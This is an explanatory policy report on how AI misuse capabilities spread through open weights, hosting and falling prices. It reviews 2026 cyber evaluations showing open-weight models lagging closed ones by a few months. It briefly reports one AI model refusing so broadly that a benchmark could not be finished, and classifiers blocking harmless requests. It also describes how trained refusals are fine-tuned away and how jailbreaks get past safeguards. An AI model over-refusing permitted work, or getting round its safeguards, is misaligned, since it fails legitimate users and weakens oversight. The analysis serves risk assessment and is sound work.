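# Access-Path and Price-Driven Diffusion in AI Misuse Threat Models

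## How an AI capability reaches someone who would misuse it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers its main forms: criminal uses such as scams and blackmail, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Anyone who wants to misuse a model in these ways needs access to one that is good enough and the money to run it, and both can change quickly.

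The American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 as a closed model, which people can use only through an interface the company controls. It was then among the strongest models at computer-security work. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave both the same 70 security exercises, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those suited to a specialist with over ten years' experience. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rated the two as similar on cyber capability.

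GLM-5.2 did less well on AISI's longer exercises, in which a model must carry an attack through a simulated company network without help. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI has fewer of these exercises and gives them less weight. It put the gap at four to seven months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a similar gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

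GLM-5.2 was also cheaper than Opus 4.6, costing $6.12 per task at advertised prices compared with $15.17, on the exercises that both models solved every time. Prices were falling generally: Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given score on standard tests drops by a factor of five to ten each year, or roughly 13 to 17 per cent a month if the fall is steady. Prices can also fall without the release of a new downloadable model. On 30 July 2026, for example, OpenAI cut the price of its closed model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent (Willison, 2026).

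So within a few months a copy of this capability existed outside Anthropic's control, and the work cost less. Because the GLM-5.2 release brought both changes at once, it is hard to tell what each one does for an attacker.

### Weights, inference and tokens

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This is expensive. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the American research institute RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

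Inference means running the finished model to get output. Sellers usually charge for it by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. RAND estimated the cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

The contrast between those figures explains why it matters so much who holds the weights. To reproduce the weights, a rival needs the computing power, data and know-how that went into training. According to RAND, someone with a copy needs only the computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together), which they may be able to work out from the weights.

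Token prices differ widely between models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) compares prices from early 2025. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while DeepSeek charged $0.27 and $1.10 for V3.

A job costs the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, which can be very large. Many models now produce intermediate steps before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues report especially large gains on complex problems when developers let models spend more computing power this way. In AISI's simulated networks, a single run could use 100 million tokens. A run of that size cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far into the network as the other two, so its price advantage is smaller than it seems.

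### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and decides who may send text to the model and get text back. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to trusted organisations that defend software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in) from start to finish on its own.

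When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own machines or on rented ones. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, points out that these users need not share any data with the developer. A hospital or a bank may want that privacy, but it also makes misuse harder for anyone to notice. Open weights also let researchers study the model directly, and businesses that build on them know that the developer cannot change or discontinue their copy.

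Running a large model is expensive, even though the download may be free. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. Much smaller models, including some that DeepSeek derived from its large ones, run on a personal computer. Renting is often easier, either by the hour from a cloud provider or by the token from a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can monitor its customers and block them, much as the developer of a closed model can. Somebody who uses an open-weight model may therefore be under some supervision if they go through a hosting company, but not if they run it on their own hardware.

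### Which safeguards survive a download

Several safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model's weights. The developer can have staff or software monitor use for signs of abuse, and can run classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It can also limit how much each customer uses, ban accounts, or withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses these options, because others can copy the files and run them without monitoring.

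Such controls can turn one model into two different products. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes them as identical except that Fable 5 does not respond to requests about certain subjects, including security, biology and chemistry. Fable 5 also degrades its answers about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and at first kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The safeguards also affect honest users. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, Anthropic said they triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

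Trained refusals, by contrast, come with a downloaded model, because the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests and that training is part of the weights. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and AISI says that refusal training is often easy to reverse this way.

Some open-weight models have weak safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in cyberattacks or dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. CAISI called the model's safeguards mixed, but it also found that they allowed help with building exploits. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against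 Claude models with safeguards in place. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. However, AISI, which doesn't sell models, found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* records that Z.ai then published them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter the files.

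How people get access to a model affects how to read its test results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and it warns that the results do not show what a member of the public could get from the models. For an open-weight model, the tested version is much closer to the available one, because users can switch the safeguards off too.

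### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about. For AI misuse, it needs an actor with a goal, some level of skill and a budget. It also needs a capability that would help, an access path, and the harm that would follow. An access path is a route by which a person can use the capability, such as a developer's paid service, downloaded weights, stolen weights or a rival's model. For example, five people with $100,000 might use a downloaded model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. This is specific enough for a reader to ask whether five people could run the model, whether it is good enough for the job, and whether $100,000 would cover it. The claim that "criminals could use AI for hacking" leaves out most of these details.

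Developers are often vague about who might misuse their models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic's policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and some describe no attacker at all. Major publishers of open weights, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not specified an attacker, although they cannot correct a mistake after release.

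Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Zhang based the money levels on what real attackers spent, in 2026 dollars.

| Budget | A case at this level |
|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | The stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 (about $75 at most) |
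| $1,000 to $50,000 | The attempted bombing of German trains in 2006 |
| $50,000 to $1 million | The attacks of September 11, 2001 (about $900,000) |
| $1 million to $10 million | The campaigns of the Conti ransomware group |
| Over $10 million | The sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo (about $69 million) |

The most expensive of these cost nearly a million times as much as the cheapest. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all fell within the two lowest cost levels. Records of expensive operations are scarce, and Zhang treats the top level as provisional.

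People also vary in their skill with AI. At the lowest of Zhang's five levels, a person types requests into an existing service. At the second, they can install and run a model without help. They can't alter the weights directly until the fourth level. A person needs that skill to remove a model's trained refusals, unless someone else has already removed them and shared the modified model.

RAND had earlier sorted attackers into five categories on a single scale to judge who could steal a model's weights. Each category has all the abilities of those below it. The second is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks and up to $10,000. The highest is a top-priority operation by a leading state, with a budget of up to $1 billion. One scale is easier to use than six, but it treats money, skill and patience as rising together, which they often don't.

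One of Zhang's invented profiles is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology and access to a shared university laboratory, who works alone for months on less than $1,000. Another is a criminal group of five with between $50,000 and $1 million, who can build their own tools around an AI model but know little about their target and want to be paid within a week. It is unclear whether the researcher is held back by a lack of money for tokens, a classifier that blocks questions about biology, or laboratory work that no model can do. It is also unclear whether the criminals would gain more from a model that nobody can ban them from using or from ten times as many attempts for the same money.

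## The two kinds of diffusion and a test for telling them apart

In access-path diffusion, a capability spreads because a new access path opens or the controls on an existing one weaken. A new path opens when a developer publishes a model's weights, someone steals them, or a rival sells a comparable model. Controls weaken when a developer relaxes its classifiers or a trick for getting past them becomes widely known. In price-driven diffusion, a capability spreads because running it costs less on paths that already exist.

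One way to separate the two kinds of diffusion is to imagine each change without the other. Suppose Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, but it had cost as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6 ($15.17 per task in AISI's comparison). The release would still have helped people whom Anthropic had banned, people whose requests its classifiers block, and people who avoid its models because they expect the company to notice them. An ordinary paying customer would have had a second supplier at the same price and little reason to switch.

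Now suppose that Z.ai had published nothing, and that Anthropic had cut the price of Opus 4.6 to $6.12 per task, the cost of GLM-5.2. Every existing customer would have saved 60 per cent on each task, including any who were misusing the model undetected. A customer with a fixed budget could have run two and a half times as many tasks, but a banned user would have gained nothing.

The counterfactual test compares who gains when a path opens at fixed prices with who gains when the price falls and the paths stay fixed. Some people gain only when both change. A banned user who can afford $10 per task can't pay for an open model at $15.17 and can't access a cheaper closed one, but can use GLM-5.2, an open model, at $6.12. The separate effects of the two changes therefore may not add up to their joint effect.

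Some real events come close to one kind or the other. OpenAI's price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna left the access path unchanged, while GLM-5.2 mainly changed the access path for some users. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), which examines how AI can help security teams write and share reports about attacks, gives the cost of running one set of tests at list prices: about $84 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, $75 with GLM-5.2 and $207 with Claude Opus 4.8. Someone switching from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would save only 11 per cent, but could keep their data on their own hardware. Someone switching from Opus 4.8 could do the same and would save 64 per cent. The models weren't equally good at everything. When GLM-5.2 picked out technical traces of an attack, about half of its answers were wrong.

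Of 18 security practitioners in a survey that the paper draws on, 13 named data privacy as an obstacle to using AI and 6 named cost. Attackers also have reasons to keep their requests away from AI developers.

### Cheaper training and the "access effect"

The word "access" has a different meaning in an earlier model of how AI capabilities spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) studies the cost of training an AI model. It defines "compute efficiency" as the relationship between a developer's spending on training compute and the resulting model's performance.

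Compute efficiency improves in two ways. Chips do more work for the same money. The price performance of AI processors doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms also get the same result from fewer operations. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, they halved the computing power needed to reach 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Together these rates would halve the cost of training about every six and a half months. The paper's prices for an image classifier of that accuracy fit this rate, falling from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

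The mathematics is short. Let i be the investment in dollars, H(i) the number of operations that it buys, and A(b) the performance that a developer gets from b operations. Then

performance = A(H(i))

Both H and A improve over time, which shifts the curve of performance against investment. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The performance achieved with a given investment also rises, which they call the performance effect. They took both terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to the amount of data needed for training.

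Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, who each spend a constant amount on training. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor has a much better model, because the same improvements helped everyone.

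The lead can shrink if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a large investor gains very little by spending more, while others can still catch up. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the work, Heim and Pilz add that capabilities tend to spread this way even if the leaders don't share their models.

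The access effect is a fall in the cost of training a model. Despite its name, it is not access-path diffusion, because it does not change who can use a model that already exists. Nor is it price-driven diffusion, which concerns the cost of running a model. The distinction matters because training remains expensive long after running has become cheap. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match the model's performance for a tenth of that, which is still $460,000. Someone who downloads a finished model does not pay for its training.

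In the basic model, people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in the paper, where they discuss paid services, published weights and the theft of weights by spies, all of which are access paths. In their example, the individual waits through three rounds of improvement for capability X, but if the large investor published its weights, the wait could end that day.

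### What an attack costs

A simple formula helps to show when access matters more than price. It is only an illustration, with invented figures, and doesn't come from a published study. On any one access path, an attack costs

C = S + F + n·p

Here S is the access barrier, meaning what an attacker must spend or risk to use the path at all, including to get past safeguards and avoid detection. F is the fixed cost of hosting the model, such as the cost of buying chips. The number of runs is n, and the price per run is p. The attacker works out C for every path, chooses the one with the lowest C, and goes ahead if the expected gain is greater than that C. Access-path diffusion adds a path to the comparison or lowers S on an existing one. Price-driven diffusion lowers p, and sometimes F.

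Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use a similar formula for the cost of searching software for security flaws. They multiply the tokens in an average run by the token prices and the number of runs, then add the cost of tools. For Opus 4.6 they use a price of $5 for every million tokens the model reads and $25 for every million it writes, so a run that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $15 in tokens.

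Failed runs also count towards n. Pesoli and colleagues discuss a search in which Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs of Claude Mythos Preview. The run that found the best-known flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, cost less than $50. But nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw also includes failed runs.

The inference share is the fraction of the total that goes on running the model, or n·p divided by C. Suppose that the price per run falls by a fraction d, while the attacker stays on the same path and makes the same number of runs. The attacker saves d·n·p. As a fraction of the original total, that is

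saving = d × (n·p / C)

The effect of a small price change on the total cost is therefore proportional to the inference share. If the share is 10 per cent, halving the price lowers the total cost by 5 per cent, and free inference would lower it by only 10 per cent. The same rule applies to a large price cut unless it leads the attacker to change paths or make more runs.

When the cheapest path is closed, an attacker moves to the next cheapest, so the attacker's cost rises only by the difference between the two. If both cost the same, closing one leaves the attacker's cost unchanged. Likewise, a new path helps an attacker only if it is cheaper than every existing one.

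This reasoning is familiar in computer security. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes how to draw all the routes to an attacker's goal as a branching diagram. The costs of steps that must all be completed are added together, while a set of alternatives costs as much as the cheapest one. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way for a thief to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, the necessary bribe rises to $80,000, but the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, presumably because the thief can hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

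Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, found a similar limit when modelling online propaganda. The propagandists can pay people to write posts, use a closed language model whose developer monitors them, or run an open one. If the only alternative to the closed model is human writers, the best possible monitoring adds between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million to the cost of ten million posts, depending on how reliable the model is. If there is also an open model that works 90 per cent as well, and both models produce usable posts more than half the time, monitoring adds less than $250,000, because beyond that point the propagandists switch to the open model.

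### Two worked examples

Suppose an attacker wants a closely guarded capability but needs little of it. Getting past the developer's identity checks and safeguards undetected costs $50,000, hosting costs nothing, and running the model costs $1,000. A second attacker wants to send a million messages at one cent each, and getting access costs only $1,000.

| | Guarded capability | Mass messaging |
|---|---|---|
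| Access barrier (S) | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Fixed hosting cost (F) | $0 | $0 |
| Running the model (n·p) | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Total (C) | $51,000 | $11,000 |
| Inference share | 2% | 91% |
| Total after a tenfold price fall | $50,100 (2% lower) | $2,000 (82% lower) |
| Total after the barrier disappears | $3,000 (94% lower) | $10,000 (9% lower) |

The barrier to the guarded capability disappears because someone publishes the weights of an equivalent model. The attacker must then spend $2,000 on hosting, so the total is $3,000 rather than $1,000. For the messages, S falls to zero and nothing else changes.

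A tenfold price fall saves an attacker nine-tenths of the cost of running the model, while a path without a barrier saves S, less any new hosting cost. In the guarded case the path saves $48,000, so the price fall would save more only if running the model cost over about $53,000. An attacker would need more than fifty times as much inference to reach that cost.

The order of events also matters. Once the open path exists, running the model accounts for a third of the attacker's $3,000, so a tenfold price fall cuts the total by 30 per cent. It saves the same $900 as before, but that is now a larger share of the total because the large access barrier is gone. A capability can therefore be limited only by access at first and later become sensitive to price.

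We can't predict from percentages alone whether anyone will attack, because that also depends on how much the attacker expects to make. Someone who expects to make $10,000 from the guarded capability would not pay $51,000 or $50,100 for it, but might pay $3,000. Someone who expects to make $5,000 from the messages would be put off by a cost of $11,000 or $10,000, but not by $2,000. An attacker who is already sending messages may spend the savings on more of them. With $11,000, they could send ten million messages after the price fall, compared with 1.1 million if only the barrier disappeared.

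The messaging example assumes that the barrier stays at $1,000 however many messages the attacker sends, which may be wrong if the developer is monitoring use. In Musser's model, a developer can catch a propagandist repeatedly, and each ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, at an average cost of $6.84. If the developer catches one message in a thousand, a million messages lead to about a thousand bans, and S rises to $6,840. A tenfold price fall then saves 53 per cent, and an unmonitored path saves 41 per cent. If the developer catches one in a hundred, S is $68,400, the price fall saves 11 per cent, and the unmonitored path saves 87 per cent. Even cheap bulk work can therefore depend mainly on access when monitoring is good and there is no other path.

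In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) instead represent access with a single multiplier. They estimate the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm from each success. They then multiply the harm due to AI by a number that depends on how the developer released the model. It is 1 for a public paid service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. They chose these values themselves, as an illustration. The multiplier is convenient for comparing release decisions, but it can't separate access from price, because publishing weights often changes both.

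### Hard cases

The definitions depend on what has changed, and some changes are awkward to classify.

**Stolen accounts.** Solaiman and colleagues list stolen and leaked API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service, among the risks of offering a model through an API. A stolen key is a new access path even though the thief pays nothing, because the published price hasn't changed and the key has its own access barriers, such as having to obtain it and the risk that the owner will notice. The counterfactual test shows why thieves might want one. A banned person would benefit from the key even at full price, whereas a person who could have opened an account would benefit only because someone else pays.

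Free credits, by contrast, lower the price of an access path that malicious users already have. Cloud companies and developers often give these credits to customers, and Solaiman and colleagues note that malicious users can take advantage of them.

Stolen accounts also give access to a closed model to people its developer meant to exclude. Anterola and colleagues argue that anyone auditing a restricted release would need to know how often attackers take over accounts and how easily people can get access through someone else.

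**Hosted open-weight models.** A developer that publishes a model's weights opens an access path for people who can run the model themselves. A company that hosts the model opens another, with a lower F but, if it monitors its customers, a higher S. If hosts later compete and lower their prices, the resulting spread is price-driven diffusion.

The fixed cost can be large. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the recommended chips for running DeepSeek V3 cost about $256,000 before servers. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens in early 2025, so the same money would have bought about 233 billion tokens. Few attackers would need that many, so renting is usually cheaper, though an attacker who highly values privacy may still prefer to buy the chips.

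The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes resources and expertise. Hosting weakens this argument for running a model, but the argument is stronger for fine-tuning, which still takes chips and skill.

**Small models on home computers.** *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) treats open weights, use on consumer hardware and hosted services as lowering different parts of the cost. In the formula, open weights mainly lower S. A model that runs on a home computer lowers F, to nearly nothing for someone who already owns a suitable machine.

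A new downloadable model for home computers opens an access path if only a closed model had the same capability before. If people could already download a large model with that capability, the change is price-driven. Compression, for example, is price-driven because it lowers the cost of running a model that people can already get. Developers store each of the model's weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory. On Solaiman and colleagues' figures, storing the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 8 bits instead of 16 lowers the cost of the necessary chips from about $300,000 to $200,000.

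A price fall of this kind can still change how much supervision an attacker faces. Someone who could previously afford only a hosted model might buy hardware and avoid the host's monitoring, because F has fallen far enough to make a private path the cheapest one. The cause is still price, although the person's main gain may be privacy.

A company may be able to build a rival model only because training has become cheaper. This still counts as access-path diffusion, because the model is a new access path for everyone who can use it.

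### What the formula leaves out

Labour is the most obvious omission. In Musser's model, people review each post before it goes out. The middle estimates imply that a review costs about six cents and inference about one cent, so inference is around 14 per cent of the total cost even with no access barrier. A tenfold fall in the price of inference would cut that total by 13 per cent. Inference had a much higher share in the messaging example because nobody checked the messages. Token prices have fallen since 2023, which makes the share in Musser's model smaller still unless propagandists use more tokens or fewer reviewers.

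Searching for software flaws can also take a lot of human work. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox and submitted 112 reports, of which 22 were real vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking 112 reports, at half an hour to two hours each, would cost between $5,600 and $56,000. That is the cost for a defender, and an attacker may be less thorough, but the checking could easily cost as much as running the model, or more.

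The formula also treats runs on different models as equally useful. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 took over a simulated company network in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. If those rates were exact and each attempt were independent, an attacker would need an average of five runs with GPT-5.5 to succeed, and fewer than two with Mythos Preview. A GPT-5.5 run would have to cost about a third as much as a Mythos Preview run for the two models to cost the same per success. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate, and two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 56 per cent.

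An attacker may also find a cheaper method that needs no AI. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 data-breach figures, in which attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 20 per cent of cases, misusing login details in 22 per cent and phishing in 16 per cent. If using stolen passwords is cheaper than searching for new flaws, a modest fall in the cost of searching won't change the attacker's choice. The formula can cover this if the comparison includes a path that uses no AI model, as Musser's does with human writers.

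People don't always choose the cheapest option, though. Musser points out that fake videos remained a minor part of Russia's propaganda for years, even though some analysts had expected Russia to flood the West with them once the technology existed. Propagandists may stick with what they know, or adopt a new tool only when it becomes easy to use. A price cut or a new download might then have little effect until someone builds a convenient program around the tool.

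Money is also only one of the six attributes in Zhang's description of attackers. A person who can't install a model gains little from free weights, and an organisation may have the money but not the time. The formula also leaves out intent. It covers people who already want to attack and weigh the cost, but it doesn't show how many of them there are. Schneier notes that organised criminals may accept the possibility of prison and some terrorists are willing to die, so the same chance of detection may strongly deter one attacker and barely deter another.

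Finally, some attacks need materials and equipment as well as information. A biological weapon, for example, requires a laboratory and biological material. If these cost $500,000, the total in the guarded example rises to $551,000. The open path would then save about 9 per cent instead of 94, and the tenfold price fall would save less than 0.2 per cent. If the attacker can't get the materials at any price, neither change makes the attack possible.

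## Open weights: how capabilities leave a developer's control, and how soon

Publishing a model's weights opens an access path that nobody can fully close again. The capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance on another access path. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models between two and seven months behind the best closed models. Models small enough to run on a home computer have lagged by up to a year.

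### From upload to private copy

Developers sometimes offer a new model as a service before they publish its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Z.ai planned a similar delay for GLM-5.3. Until the developer publishes the weights, the model is effectively closed, and the developer can still read requests, add filters or decide not to publish.

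Once a developer uploads the weights to a platform such as Hugging Face, anyone can copy them. The platform can later remove the files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, because it makes copies harder to find. But removal doesn't affect the copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere.

A developer cannot monitor private copies of its model, so it will probably learn of an attack only if the victim or the police find out which model the attacker used.

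The developer also loses the ability to repair the model for everyone. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects) in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can patch these models on their own servers. A developer of open weights can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the flawed one can keep it. Businesses that built products on the flawed version also keep its weaknesses until they update.

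Finally, users can train away the model's refusals and share the altered copy.

### How often open-weight models refuse

Even before anyone alters them, some open-weight models rarely refuse computer security requests that don't state a malicious purpose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two tests of refusals in this area. In the first, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and publicly known jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. In the second, it was given ten exploit development tasks with no stated malicious purpose, and it never refused.

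The exploit tasks are more relevant to real misuse, since an attacker has little reason to announce a bad intention. Their results also match SaferAI's test, in which GLM-5.2 refused nothing. The Next Web reports that in the same evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark. Such broad refusals would presumably also frustrate a security team testing its own systems.

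Other open-weight models behaved similarly. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint British and American tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused AISI's exercises.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested and less often than the other Chinese ones. The test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a high score does not mean that the model would have helped anyone.

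CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact and notes that the results are therefore only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### Hardware, skill and hosting

Someone who has downloaded a large model still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone need 2.8 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 20 of them, or 10 if the user compressed the weights to half that size. That many chips are far beyond a hobbyist's budget, and connecting them to work as one machine takes expertise.

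Renting chips in the cloud, as CAISI did to run GLM-5.2, avoids buying them but still requires someone who can install and configure the model. Hosting companies provide the chips and do this setup, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that they sell a model's output cheaply.

For an attacker, the remaining barrier is often finding a host that won't notice misuse or doesn't care about it. Kimi K3's licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, which may give Moonshot some influence over large, law-abiding hosts. The requirement has no practical effect on criminal hosts and doesn't cover a company's internal use.

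Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a black market in hosted models to emerge, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords. Sellers would offer both access to a model and the software that lets it work through a long task. If that happens, customers won't need the chips or skill to set this up themselves. They would share the fixed cost of hosting, but they would also have to take the risk of letting a criminal see their requests.

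A model that runs on one consumer graphics card can be used without a hosting provider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, summarises an August 2025 study by Somala and Emberson, which found that models of this size match the performance of the best AI systems within a year. If that still holds, a model running on a gaming computer should match the general performance of Claude Opus 4.6 by about February 2027. However, the study is more than a year old, and general performance is a poor guide to how well models carry out long cyberattacks, where small models may be much further behind.

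### AISI's study of the cyber lag

AISI's July 2026 study is the most detailed public measurement of the lag for a dangerous capability. One of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each covering a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Of these tasks, 18 suit a novice with a technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years' security experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

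AISI then matched each open-weight model with closed models that had a similar average success rate. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI chose the 70 tasks from a set of 96 so that it could compare the results with earlier ones. When it ran all 96 with a limit of 50 million tokens, each open model still matched the same closed models.

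The other kind of test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Its overall performance was level with that of Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier.

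On the network test, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models even when it was new. V4-Pro must therefore lag the best models by more than seven months on this test. The study's overall estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 on both the network test and the narrow tasks, but it fits V4-Pro only on the narrow tasks.

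In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months behind closed models. The gap seems to have narrowed since then. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, but AISI warns that this result does not predict how quickly open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest advances it had seen. Opus 4.6 came out before those advances.

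AISI gives several other limits of the study. It didn't tune the open-weight models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. When a model stalls in a simulated network, the results don't show whether it lacks the security skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan. The networks have no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The study covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't estimate the lag in biology or any other field.

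### Other measurements

CAISI combined several benchmarks into one score for each model. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, which implies a lag of four months, the same as on AISI's narrow tasks. GLM-5.2's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

Researchers at Epoch AI found the opposite pattern, with a shorter lag for general ability than for cyber. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025. On Epoch's separate cyber index, Barry put GLM-5.3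 six to seven months behind in October 2026.

It is unclear whether open-weight models are further behind on cyber tasks than on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests they may be, because closed models block cyber answers that rivals could otherwise train on. But CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 doesn't fit that explanation.

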